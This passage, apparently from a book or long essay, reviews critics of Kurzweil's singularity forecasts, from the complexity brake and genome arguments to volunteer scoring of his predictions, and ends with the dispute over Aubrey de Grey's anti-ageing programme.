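Modis's rule about knees also proved wrong for computing. It allowed for hundredfold growth, but Kurzweil reported an 11,200-fold gain in 2024.

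Modis's complaints about the data are still valid. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient on his graphs as evidence of a good fit, but a nearly vertical line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly. The milestone data were even weaker, since Modis had supplied the dates for one list and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil also counted Modis's average of 13 lists as an independent source, alongside the original lists.

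People also remember recent events better than distant ones, so milestones will cluster near the present in almost any list. An acquaintance told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. An exponential fitted to his milestones predicted a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year, neither of which happened. This failure undermines Kurzweil's claim that one law of acceleration runs through the history of the universe. It does not refute his date of 2045, which he calculated from computing power.

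### The complexity brake

In October 2011, months after *Time* put Kurzweil's prediction on its cover, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged him about software in an *MIT Technology Review* essay titled "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They argued that a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

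Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow rather than accelerate, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more". Closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they also compared the brain to a bird, because a complete account of a bird's anatomy would not explain how it flies.

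Such a brake could keep exponentially improving tools from producing exponential progress in understanding. Suppose each step in understanding the brain takes twice as much work as the one before, while scanners and computers double in power every year. Scientists would then complete one step a year, so their understanding would grow only linearly.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated, based on Moore's law, that working out the interactions among 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. He also saw a way to make the problem manageable, since engineers understand large electronic circuits by grouping the parts into modules. Two million neurons form about 2 trillion pairs. If they fell into 20,000 groups of 100, and each group dealt with the others as a single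 unit, there would be only about 300 million pairs to study. The task is therefore much smaller if the brain is built from modules, but how modular it is remains an open question in neuroscience.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book and had cited only the 2001 essay. To rebut the charge that software was not improving, he cited an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that software can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem, but it is poor evidence about the brain because Grötschel's colleagues knew exactly what they were trying to compute.

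In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011) rejected the premise that people must understand a system before they can reproduce it, arguing that scanning lets researchers model and simulate it anyway. But someone has to decide which details the scan must capture, and that takes some understanding of how the brain works.

Engineers have since made great progress towards human-level AI through deep learning, in which they train many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. They did not have to fully understand the brain first, and they do not fully understand the resulting networks. Deep learning belongs to the third option in AI Impacts' summary, creating something from scratch, which Allen and Greaves also had to rule out to reach their conclusion. Their complexity brake did not stop progress in AI, but it remains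 a strong objection to Kurzweil's plan of copying the brain region by region, and to mind uploading, which depends on the same kind of knowledge of the brain.

### Is the brain's design in the genome?

Kurzweil had long argued that the brain's design could not be as complicated as it looked, because the genome that produces it is small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded up to 800 million. Much of it is repetitive. One sequence, known as Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, and a computer can store it once with a list of where it appears. Kurzweil estimated that this kind of compression would reduce the genome to about 50 million bytes. He had given a figure of 23 million in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge,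 and remarked that Microsoft Word was bigger.

The finished brain holds far more information than the genome. Kurzweil estimated that it has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing where each connection leads would take some 460 trillion bytes, about 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram. Kurzweil inferred that it instead contains procedures that wire the brain partly at random, and that experience then refines the wiring. He concluded that engineers needed to discover only these procedures.

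In August 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this reasoning on his blog after reading a news report of a talk by Kurzweil. The report wrongly had Kurzweil predicting that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. Kurzweil corrected this to two decades. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that he did not care about the correction, because Kurzweil had given no good reason for any date.

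Myers mainly argued that the genome is not a program for the brain. Genes specify proteins and help control when cells make them. A brain develops because billions of cells divide, move, signal to one another and respond to their surroundings, and the DNA contains no description of the result. To get from the sequence to a brain, a scientist would have to know how the proteins fold, how they interact and what the cells then do, and a count of the genome's bytes includes none of this. In computing terms, one can learn little from a program's length without the machine that runs it, which in this case is a living embryo.

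Kurzweil replied that he had proposed to study the brain itself, not to work it out from its DNA, and had used the genome only to show that the brain's design contained a manageable amount of information. But he had invited the misreading by writing elsewhere that, because its design was in the genome, the brain was "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

Kurzweil was right that a short set of inherited instructions can produce an enormously complicated brain, but the length of the instructions does not show how long it will take to discover what they do. Modern AI offers a partial parallel. The programs that engineers write to train a neural network are tiny compared with the billions of numbers that training produces, which supports Kurzweil's idea that learning can supply most of the complexity. But the engineers still struggle to explain the trained network, even though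 they can read every line of the program that trained it, and this supports Myers's objection. Kurzweil's genome argument gave no basis for predicting when the brain would be reverse-engineered, and later progress in AI has not provided one.

### Aaronson's doubts

In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, Douglas Hofstadter compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with "dog excrement". He thought that both men were clever and that some of their ideas were sound, but that readers could not easily separate those ideas from the nonsense.

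*The Singularity Is Far* (2008), by Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at MIT, is the most careful sceptical response of these years, partly because it concedes so much. Aaronson considered Kurzweil a "humane idealist" and shared his ethics. He saw nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature, and wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would free the world from loneliness, disease and death. He also held that if machines demanded rights with originality, humour and wit, people would have to grant them, and that John Searle's denial that machines think would then amount to xenophobia.

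Aaronson doubted only the timing of the book's predictions. His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where a researcher can state a problem perfectly clearly and still have no idea how to solve it. People in such fields learn to look for an easier question that they must answer first. Aaronson thought that many such questions remained to be answered before people could build human-level AI or defeat death. Great mathematicians had sometimes solved such hard problems, he wrote, but none could have said beforehand how far away the solution was.

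He gave four other reasons for not devoting his life to the singularity:

- The more distant a goal is, the likelier people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
- A few able people were already studying the subject, so others could usefully do something else.
- The "doomsday argument" gave him pause. If humanity had billions of glorious years ahead, people alive now would be among the very first humans, which would be a surprising coincidence. If civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they industrialise, living at such a time is what most people should expect.
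- His own experience of AI had been humbling. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test. He finished the user interface and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He also doubted that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Every computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other, given enough time and memory, so he thought humans might still follow a much faster mind's thoughts in extreme slow motion. But a person who needed a century to follow one day's decisions would have no practical say in them.

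Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that Moore's law could not be used to predict when AI would arrive, but accused Aaronson of mistaking his ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, observed that almost none of humanity's achievements had come from millennia of steady progress towards a fixed goal.

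Yudkowsky's objection was sound, and it followed from Aaronson's own main reason. If nobody can tell how far away the goal is, nobody can justify saying "millennia" either. AI advanced so quickly that this guess soon looked much worse than Kurzweil's date, and Aaronson has since retracted it. His warning about distant goals has held up better, since building capable AI turned out not to require copying the brain. His doubts also still apply to uploading and ending death, where many of the easier questions remain open.

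In 2010, after the *New York Times* ran a long and friendly article on Kurzweil, the science journalist John Horgan replied with *Singularity Schtick* on a Scientific American blog, conceding almost nothing. He called the singularity movement a cult and suspected that Kurzweil might be repeating the predictions to sell books, lectures and supplements. The *Times* had implied that the idea deserved respect because accomplished people believed it. Horgan answered that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their beliefs didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

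Horgan, who had debated Kurzweil in 2008, made a serious argument along with the abuse. He compared Kurzweil's promises with recent results in medicine. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, geneticists had found few of the genetic causes of common diseases. Several targeted cancer drugs and a string of treatments for Alzheimer's disease had failed. Researchers kept finding more complexity in both genes and brains. This was good evidence against an early end to ageing, but it had little bearing on whether computers would become intelligent. Horgan did not distinguish between the two questions. He returned to the subject in 2025.

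### The AI researchers' panel

At the Stanford symposium of 2000, an anonymous commenter asked why nobody consulted the people who worked on machine learning. In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for American AI researchers, consulted them. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the chairs. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

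AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence. It also asked the panel to separate myth from reality in public anxieties about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines. After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. They said the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly described their own field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

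In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published the panel's interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They named Kurzweil as the best-known source of the utopian view and discussed it alongside the catastrophes in novels and films. One subgroup recommended telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

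The report hardly explained why. It gave no probabilities or dates, and no argument that a machine could not design a better machine. The panel's opinion is good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging whether they were right. The researchers knew the methods of the day very well, and those methods gave them no reason to expect a sudden advance, but their confidence about timing now looks misplaced.

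The panel took some dangers seriously. Members agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. A subgroup on nearer problems warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims. Another subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake.

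### Chalmers and his critics

The philosopher David Chalmers had studied in Hofstadter's laboratory and had thought about an intelligence explosion since the early 1990s. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that philosophers and scientists had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books. He called their resistance "a shame" and suggested that they were put off because the idea seemed speculative. He argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion justified serious study, because it might cure every disease or end the human race.

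His remedy was to set out the argument so that critics would have to say which step they rejected:

1. There will be human-level AI, which he defined as AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers made each step conditional on nothing preventing it, such as a war or a deliberate ban. He used "before long" to mean within centuries for the first step, and "soon after" to mean within decades for the others. He supported the first step mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely. He set Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence through behaviour.

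Chalmers rejected Kurzweil's reasoning about dates. Like John Holland at Stanford, he thought software was the main bottleneck, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses. In his reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, about eleven more who were sympathetic, three who were mildly sceptical and about seven who were wholly sceptical. He classed eight contributors, including Kurzweil, as AI researchers, and six of the eight were in the two favourable groups. The AAAI panel had been largely sceptical in 2009. Neither group shows what AI researchers as a whole believed, partly because people who write articles about the singularity are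 more likely than most to take it seriously.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements may shrink. If the first gain is 1 unit and each later gain is half the last, the total gain never exceeds 2 units. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least some fixed size, which rules out such a series. This answers the logical objection, but critics can still doubt that machines will keep making improvements of that size, as Chalmers accepted.

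The argument for an explosion also involves shrinking numbers, in this case the time between improvements. If AIs take two years to design computers twice as fast, and then run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, as Chalmers acknowledged. Whether progress explodes or fades therefore depends on how fast the problems get harder compared with how fast the machines improve, and neither side had measured either rate.

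Other critics returned to complexity. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complicated to emulate in the time available. Chalmers allowed one century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were guesses. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that people would need to understand their own minds completely before they could design a greater one. Chalmers replied that machine learning might take a route quite different from human intelligence, and he has been largely right.

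Two contributors thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more pressing, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, and that millions could still work on the environment.

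A second scholarly exchange followed in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), a Springer collection with chapters by supporters and critics, and replies printed after the chapters. The editors wanted to examine the subject more rigorously because so many speculative forecasts had made it look unscientific. They gave a whole part of the book to scepticism, including Modis's chapter, an essay on a possible slowdown and two chapters that asked whether belief in the singularity or in uploading was a matter of faith. Diane Proudfoot, who had harshly reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book, wrote one of those two chapters.

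The same part reprinted the AAAI panel's interim report. One of the replies that followed agreed that AI had disappointed its founders, but warned that a breakthrough might come in the near future and that dismissing the possibility could be a historic mistake. It mentioned deep learning as an example of promising work inspired by the brain.

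## How accurate the predictions have been

By 2010 the dates of some of Kurzweil's predictions had arrived, so critics could check his results as well as his reasoning. Kurzweil judged that 86% of one set of his ten-year forecasts had come true, and admirers often cite that figure as if it covered all his predictions. Two groups of volunteers later scored the same forecasts. One group rated 42% of them true or mostly true, and the other 30%. None of these scores covers his best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029.

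### The 86% figure

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed the 147 predictions he counted for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His score is 86% if the "essentially correct" predictions count as correct, and 78% if they don't. Peter Diamandis, who founded the training company Singularity University with him, later presented the 86% as Kurzweil's record for all the predictions he had made since the 1990s.

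Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He defended this allowance with a scene from a film he was making, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In the film, Mitch Kapor therefore wins the $20,000 bet that he and Kurzweil actually made in 2002. Kurzweil asked whose vision would then have been right, since his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

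That defence is fair for a thirty-year forecast, but a two-year delay matters more in a ten-year one. Kurzweil also presented his method as a way to time inventions. The science journalist John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that a company could be in trouble if it had trusted Kurzweil and planned products around self-driving cars or widespread real-time speech translation.

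Counts of Kurzweil's predictions also vary. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who seemed to admire Kurzweil, listed seven forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that his book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94%. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book.

### Other people's scores

*Newsweek* printed a sidebar with three of Kurzweil's accurate predictions for 2009 and a larger number that it called false. In a letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*, he objected that some of these were true and that others were only a few years away. He also complained about the selection, which was reasonable because a handful of misses is weak evidence about a list of more than a hundred predictions.

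In *Forbes*, Alex Knapp reviewed Kurzweil's 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong. Kurzweil had written that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices, even outside the computer industry. Knapp answered that a decade of stagnation had followed the dot-com crash and called the forecast "Wrong in every way," a verdict that a writer at *The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, especially liked. Knapp also published Kurzweil's rebuttal, in which the *New Atlantis* writer found a few good points. Kurzweil had cited a detailed report that found his predictions highly accurate, but he did not mention that he wrote it.

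Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a more systematic check on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to score them and nine did, making 531 judgments in total. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so even someone who stopped early had scored a random sample. They rated each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they could not decide.

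Armstrong's rules favoured Kurzweil by giving his predictions until 2011 to come true and by allowing full credit for ones that now seem obvious. But Armstrong told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have gained by it.

The nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements.

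| Who scored | Forecasts for | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

(The remaining statements were partially correct in Kurzweil's counts and undecided in the volunteers'.)

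The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the statements about 2019, and rated all five false. These concerned virtual reality and remote communication, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second was that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost everything they did. Armstrong thought this would have been far from obvious in 1999.

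These percentages are hard to interpret because the volunteers didn't score another forecaster's predictions by the same rules. A forecaster can raise his score by including easy predictions, and Kurzweil's list for 2009 included continued American military dominance. Several of his predictions could also fail together if one technology was late. The volunteers may have been less charitable than he was, or unaware of some new products. Armstrong still thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reached much the same verdict in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

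### Generous and strict readings

Most of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how people read the predictions. One prediction was that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. Kurzweil marked it correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, hearing aids and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He counted any device with a processor as a computer, and treated carrying one in a pocket as close enough to having it embedded in clothing. On a strict reading the prediction was false, because few people in 2009 wore a computer in an earring, and a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing.

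Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion operations a second, by 2009. One critic called this "laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building such a machine and would start running it in 2012. It would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of late 2010. If speed doubles every year, a prediction that is off by a factor of eight in speed is only three years early. Under strict scoring the prediction is still false, because it named a year.

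The economic forecasts are harder to score. Kurzweil predicted ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", despite "occasional corrections", and he also marked this correct. His figures show that American output, after inflation, rose by about 20% between 1999 and 2009 and fell only in the last year, so Knapp went too far in calling the related forecast wrong in every way. But the prediction of "prosperity" would have left readers badly prepared for the financial crisis, and output per person rose by only 9% over the decade and fell in both 2008 and 2009.

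Combining or splitting sentences also changes the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil gets one success out of two if the parts are counted separately, but none if they are counted as one prediction, because the ambitious part failed.

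Kurzweil was also reluctant to mark any of his predictions wrong. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating to computers. In his review he acknowledged that they did not, but scored the prediction "partially correct" because a good dictation app had appeared in December 2009.

A prediction read loosely enough to count as correct may describe something that was already true when it was made. Rennie showed this with a prediction Kurzweil made to an audience in 2005, that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small. Read literally, that was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, when many people in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

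Rennie made a similar objection to the praise for Kurzweil's 1990 prediction of a worldwide computer network. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals on a system called Minitel to buy train tickets and exchange messages with strangers. Kurzweil was right that such networks would spread, but one was already in use. IEEE Spectrum still credited him with getting a lot right and being "very good on trends".

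### The 2029 forecast

Most experts who commented on Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI thought it was badly wrong. John Holland, Scott Aaronson and David Chalmers all expected it to take longer, in Aaronson's case by centuries. Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought nobody had "more than the faintest idea" how to do it. These comments are not a survey of the field, and surveys of researchers' timelines came later. Some people expected human-level AI even sooner than Kurzweil did, including Vernor Vinge, whose deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in 2023.

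As of late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast looks good. AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject, complete long professional programming tasks and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. In ordinary text conversation, people often cannot tell them from a person. Kurzweil has not yet won his bet with Kapor, because winning requires a formal test under elaborate rules the two men negotiated. If he loses, it will probably be by a few years or on a disputed definition. By the standard he proposed with his film, he has come much closer to being right than his critics.

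Not everyone accepts that human-level AI is near. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power and put it twenty years away. But superhuman AI is a higher standard than the Turing test, which a machine could pass long before it surpassed people at everything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes the opposite view from Quiggin, saying in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Altman's company sells the technology, so his opinion is weaker evidence than what the systems can do.

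The AI forecast has also held up better than Kurzweil's shorter-range ones. Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that the predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the ten years from 1999 to 2009 would become twenty, and the thirty years to 2029 would become sixty, which would put human-level AI in 2059. AI has progressed much faster than either pattern would suggest.

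Kurzweil's reasoning behind the date was only partly right. He was right that cheaper computing would matter enormously, and he predicted wide use of neural networks by 2019 at a time when many people would have dismissed the idea. But the software did not come from scanning the brain, as he had expected it would.

### What this implies for nanotechnology and the body

Kurzweil based his forecasts for computers, nanotechnology and medicine on the same law, but his record does not show that success in one field makes his forecasts in the others more reliable. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and automatic captions arrived roughly as he had described for 2019, while the carbon nanotube chips he expected by then showed no sign of arriving.

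Kurzweil's medical forecasts did worse when they included numbers. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79. His vaguer forecasts are easier to defend. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll of cancer and heart disease by 2009, and he scored this as correct because death rates had fallen. The American death rate from heart disease dropped from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. But he attributed much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he counted as early bioengineering. He also noted that the effects of new gene-based cancer drugs would appear only in statistics after 2007, the year his cancer figures stopped. A strict reader would accept that death rates fell but not that he had shown bioengineered treatments were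 the reason.

He had also given two versions of the cancer forecast. In the main text of the 1999 book, he said only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation in the same book, a woman from the future tells him that bioengineered treatments, especially these drugs, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he was not willing to make that prediction.

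Kurzweil argued in 2010 that medicine had become an information technology, and that its methods would be a million times more powerful for the same cost in twenty years, which is about what doubling every year would produce. But at the pace shown in his own heart-disease figures, the death rate would take about 23 years to halve. Cheaper gene sequencing and faster computers give researchers better tools, but these help patients only as far as they lead to treatments that work.

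Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s. They remain speculative, and nobody has yet sent one through a living person's brain.

If AI becomes much better at science than people, it may solve problems in nanotechnology and medicine that Kurzweil expected other methods to solve. Altman expects nanobots, among other advances, from AI, though Sanders also quotes him as saying that it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly very intelligent models will do such things. Success in AI is therefore a reason to expect faster progress in these fields, but it does not support Kurzweil's particular dates. His 2032 forecast for ageing is especially doubtful because, even if an AI designed the right drug tomorrow, doctors would need to observe patients for years to learn whether it worked.

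## How researchers on ageing received the promise of endless life

Kurzweil's medical forecasts concern a subject already studied by biogerontologists, who research why bodies age, and demographers, who measure how long people live. Most of those who commented on the promise of endless life rejected it. For years, though, their main opponent was not Kurzweil but Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in the genetics department at Cambridge. De Grey listed what goes wrong in an ageing body and proposed a way to repair each item, which gave biologists more specific claims to answer than Kurzweil's rising curve.

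### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 20 years. A year later she would have 19 left, but medical advances during that year add 0.3, so she has 19.3. If her remaining years keep falling by 0.7 a year, she will live about 28.6 more years instead of 20. The figure of 0.3 is realistic, since life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years over the twentieth century.

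Now suppose medicine gives her back 1.1 years every year. She has 20.1 years left after one year, 22 after twenty and 30 after a hundred. She has reached longevity escape velocity because she gains more than a year every year, but medicine would have to keep improving at that pace for as long as she wanted to live.

A few years' difference in timing can decide who benefits. Suppose the yearly gain starts at 0.3 and grows by 0.05 each year, reaching a full year in year fifteen. The woman with 20 years left never has fewer than 14 ahead of her. A man who starts with 5 years left dies in year twelve, three years before the gain reaches a full year. Kurzweil takes his supplements to avoid dying too early to benefit. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, an essay on technologists' hopes for medicine, gives Steve Jobs as an example of someone for whom the technology came too late.

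In *Escape Velocity*, De Grey (2004) made the same argument with death rates. At the ages when most people die, each extra year of age raises the yearly risk of death by about 10%. Suppose 5% of 80-year-olds and 5.5% of 81-year-olds die this year. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by 10% before next year, the surviving 80-year-olds will face a risk of just under 5% at 81, no higher than at 80. For comparison, the figures Kurzweil cited for American heart disease, one of medicine's great successes, amount to a fall of about 3% a year.

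De Grey expected all this to take a series of treatments rather than one cure. A first treatment that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a better one. If death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, he reckoned, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on death rates continuing to fall. People of 150 would suffer from kinds of damage that no doctor had ever seen, and researchers would have to learn to treat each kind before it killed them. De Grey thought researchers would manage this with growing ease.

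### De Grey's repair programme

De Grey called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Senescence is the biologists' word for decline with age. Other researchers at the time hoped to slow ageing with drugs that imitate a very low-calorie diet, which lengthens life in nearly all species tested. They often predicted that people would live about 20% longer. De Grey expected less, because he thought long-lived species would gain proportionately less from such drugs. He proposed to let the damage of ageing happen and then repair it.

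De Grey sorted the damage into seven kinds, all drawn from other people's research: lost cells, harmful cells that do not die, cancerous changes to DNA, mutations in the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, junk inside cells, junk between cells, and chemical links that stiffen tissue. Some of the proposed repairs were fairly conventional, and a drug meant to break the stiffening links had already reached clinical trials. His proposal for cancer was extreme, because he wanted to delete the genes for rebuilding telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, throughout the body. Cells, including those in tumours, need to rebuild these caps to keep dividing.

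He also named a result that he thought would convince the public. Scientists would take two-year-old mice that would normally die at three and keep them alive until five. In 2004 he gave this a high probability within ten years, if research received perhaps $100 million a year. He was more cautious about people, writing that effective treatments would probably take at least 25 years and could take 100. In 2006 his critics quoted a bolder prediction from his website, that the whole plan should work in mice within ten years and might work in people ten years after that, which would have been 2026. Nobody had produced the mice by 2014, though de Grey never had nearly as much money as he had asked for.

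### The $20,000 challenge

The surgeon Sherwin Nuland profiled de Grey in February 2005 for *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by MIT. Nuland wrote that others could challenge the science and that his own purpose was different, a remark de Grey quoted in *Aubrey de Grey Responds*. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, then promised readers that he would find a working biogerontologist to take on SENS, but he failed. Several biologists criticised the plan to him in private but none would do so in public, according to *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives. Pontin called their silence "puzzling". If de Grey was "totally nuts", he wrote, it shouldn't be hard to say what was wrong with his science.

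In July 2005 Pontin offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could convince independent judges that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine put up half the money, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had set up to promote research against ageing, put up the rest. One reader of Fight Aging! objected that no sensible expert would accept such terms. But they suited de Grey, who expected either to win the argument or to gain publicity. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge*, he predicted that he would gain credibility with every day his critics stayed silent.

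Their silence ended that November, when Huber Warner and 27 other biogerontologists published a joint statement in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They wrote that the SENS agenda was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists, a passage Fight Aging! reprinted in *Keeping Our Ivory Tower Nicely Detached From Unpleasant Realities*. They accused de Grey of presenting proposals that lacked evidence as scientific ideas, and pointed out that none of his treatments alone had ever extended the life of any organism.

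De Grey replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*. He compared his critics to Lord Kelvin, the physicist who in 1895 declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and said they had judged an engineering project as if it were a scientific theory. He wrote that Henry Ford never had to warn customers that a car's parts, taken one at a time, don't move when you pour petrol on them. He also claimed that several equally eminent scientists had refused to sign the statement, and that many of them had attended his recent conference while none of the signatories had.

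The car example is a fair answer to one of the complaints, because if seven kinds of damage can each kill, repairing only one may add little to an animal's life. But engineers test parts separately. An engine can run on a bench, and a treatment for junk inside cells should at least remove the junk and leave the cells healthier. Ford also understood how his parts worked, whereas nobody knew whether de Grey's list of damage was complete. The comparison with Kelvin is weaker, because medicine has had many more failed cures for ageing than physics has had mistaken dismissals like Kelvin's.

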